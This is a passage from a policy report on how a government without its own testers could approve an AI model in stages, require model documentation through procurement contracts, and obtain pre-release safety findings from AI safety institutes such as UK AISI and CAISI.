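Instead of answering yes or no, a ministry can approve a model for one use at a time. For Astra, Norland could have proceeded as follows:

- On 13 September (day 10), officials finish reading the system card and 50 office staff start the pilot.
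- On 8 October (day 35), they finish studying UK AISI's first finding and decide not to let the model act unattended.
- In December, the patients' chatbot opens if it passes the ministry's own test questions, which clinicians have written in the national language.
- Dose suggestions stay off until a clinical test supports them.

Under this plan, the office gets the model after 10 days, and no patient relies on it for about three months. The plan takes ministry staff time, especially for writing and marking the test questions.

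A pilot also gets harder to close as more people come to depend on it, so s in the formula rises every month. A ministry can limit this by giving the pilot an end date and requiring a new decision to extend it.

For the first stage, American agencies have USAi, a trial platform run by the General Services Administration (GSA). On 18 March 2026, CAISI agreed to help with the testing. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes the two bodies' plans for guidelines on "pre-deployment assessments" and for tools to measure how models perform once agencies are using them. GSA says CAISI will also help it choose and interpret benchmarks and test models in real federal workflows.

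"Pre-deployment" here means before an agency starts using a model, which can be long after public release. The announcements include no commitment to publish results for named models or to share any with foreign governments. GSA and NIST do plan to produce checklists for other US agencies, and if they publish them, a ministry in Norland could use them in its own pilot. This is a more realistic hope than early test results, since the American centre was still publishing testing guidance in November.

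### Contracts that require documents

US federal agencies already have to ask sellers for model documents, though mainly for a political reason. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, 11 December 2025) carries out President Trump's order against "woke AI". The memo requires agencies to make sure that the language models they buy are truthful and ideologically neutral.

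Agencies must request four things when they invite bids for a language model: an acceptable use policy, "model, system, and/or data cards", guides for users, and a way to send feedback. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless the office's director decides otherwise. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) sets out the required steps for its contracting officers. It is dated 8 May, 58 days after the March deadline, though the department may have changed other policies sooner.

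Because the rule ties the card to the purchase, an agency that requires the card with the bid will have it before signing, however late it was published. But the memorandum sets no minimum length and doesn't require results on severe risks, so a card as thin as Google's first one for Gemini 2.5 Pro could meet it. A footnote allows agencies that want more to make safety information one of the criteria for comparing bids.

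The memorandum is weakest on what happens after an agency signs a contract. Another footnote says agencies should "consider" requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds new features or components, so agencies don't have to require them. Agencies can also ask a reseller which filters, system prompts or further training it has added to the developer's model. That question is worth copying, because a hosted model can behave differently from the one described in the card. The office admits that what a reseller can provide depends on whether the developer is willing to cooperate.

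GSA has proposed a clause that would bind the developer too. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that the clause would cover contracts in which a language model processes government data. Its duties would pass down the supply chain to developers and operators that have no contract with the government.

The clause's drafting history shows that even the American government has limited bargaining power. An earlier draft would have given it a licence to use a contractor's system "for any lawful Government purpose". According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), GSA dropped that licence in the June version and exempted trade secrets from the duty to provide documents. The clause was still a proposal on 3 August, the date of *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*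 (2026) by the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents firms that sell to the government.

Norland has much less to offer a seller, so it should ask for things that cost the seller little. Its contract could require the seller to

- name the exact snapshot it supplies and give 30 days' notice before replacing it
- send every revised card, with the old figures next to the new ones
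- report incidents that involve the same model at other customers
- let the ministry run its own tests
- let the ministry leave without a penalty after a serious finding.

A government could also ask for any document the seller has already given an American agency. Since the document already exists, the seller can hardly object that providing it is too much work, though it may object that the contents are secret.

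Under such a contract, OpenAI would have told the ministry about the corrected health scores on 22 September, without the ministry having to check the card's web page. The exit term would also make a national licence easier to undo, so the ministry could sign it sooner. But some sellers may refuse the terms or charge for them. And because outsiders can't confirm which model a company is serving, the ministry could enforce the notice period only if it found out about the change.

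### What institutes share with each other

A government without testers would gain most if it received the findings of an institute that tests models early. The British institute has made several agreements with other countries that sound as if they might provide this.

The UK's memorandum of understanding with Australia dates from 25 May 2026. According to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), the two countries aim to share information on emerging capabilities and risks, exchange best practice in testing and do joint research. The UK Government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* also mentions sharing research findings and possible staff exchanges. Neither text mentions access to models or results before release, and Australia was still setting up its institute.

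Germany's agreement with Britain is similar. Germany decided to create an institute on 8 June (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*) and issued a joint statement with Britain 22 days later. The two governments promise to share best practice on evaluation, align research priorities and exchange expertise, but they don't mention results for unreleased models (German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce, *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*). Britain's partnership with Japan also concentrates on the science of evaluation (UK Government, *UK-Japan Frontier Technology Partnership*).

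None of these arrangements gives a third country a right to evidence before release. British staff could pass on a warning informally under the promise to share information about risks. But the institute keeps its pre-release tests secret even from most of its own staff, so a partner shouldn't count on being warned. The 2024 agreement between AISI and its American counterpart does cover access to models, but both institutes already had testers.

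Guidance on best practice could still help Norland write better test questions, but it won't reveal a fault in next month's model. In April 2026, Britain's technology secretary said many countries wanted to learn from AISI after its tests of Mythos, and promised guidance in July on how to evaluate models (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). On 23 July, AISI published a post on international best practice, after institutes from several countries had met in Seoul.

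Early sharing also depends on the institute getting the model early. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American officials had reviewed them. A US official quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model".

Washington then changed its mind, according to an 11 October Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister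 says*). Norland would be in an even weaker position, because its evidence would depend on decisions in both Washington and London.

Even limited sharing would help. On release day, an institute could send partner governments a one-page note listing the version it tested, the risks it examined and any serious concerns. If UK AISI had sent its first finding on Astra that way, Norland's margin at 30 days would have been 20 days instead of −5. This assumes the finding existed by 3 September, but the institute may have finished the work later.

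The institute would bear most of the risk. Developers give it their models voluntarily, and every extra government that receives results makes a leak more likely. A developer that feared leaks might stop sharing models, and then no government outside the United States would have early evidence. The institute could reduce that danger by leaving out its methods and sending the page only to governments already negotiating to buy the model.
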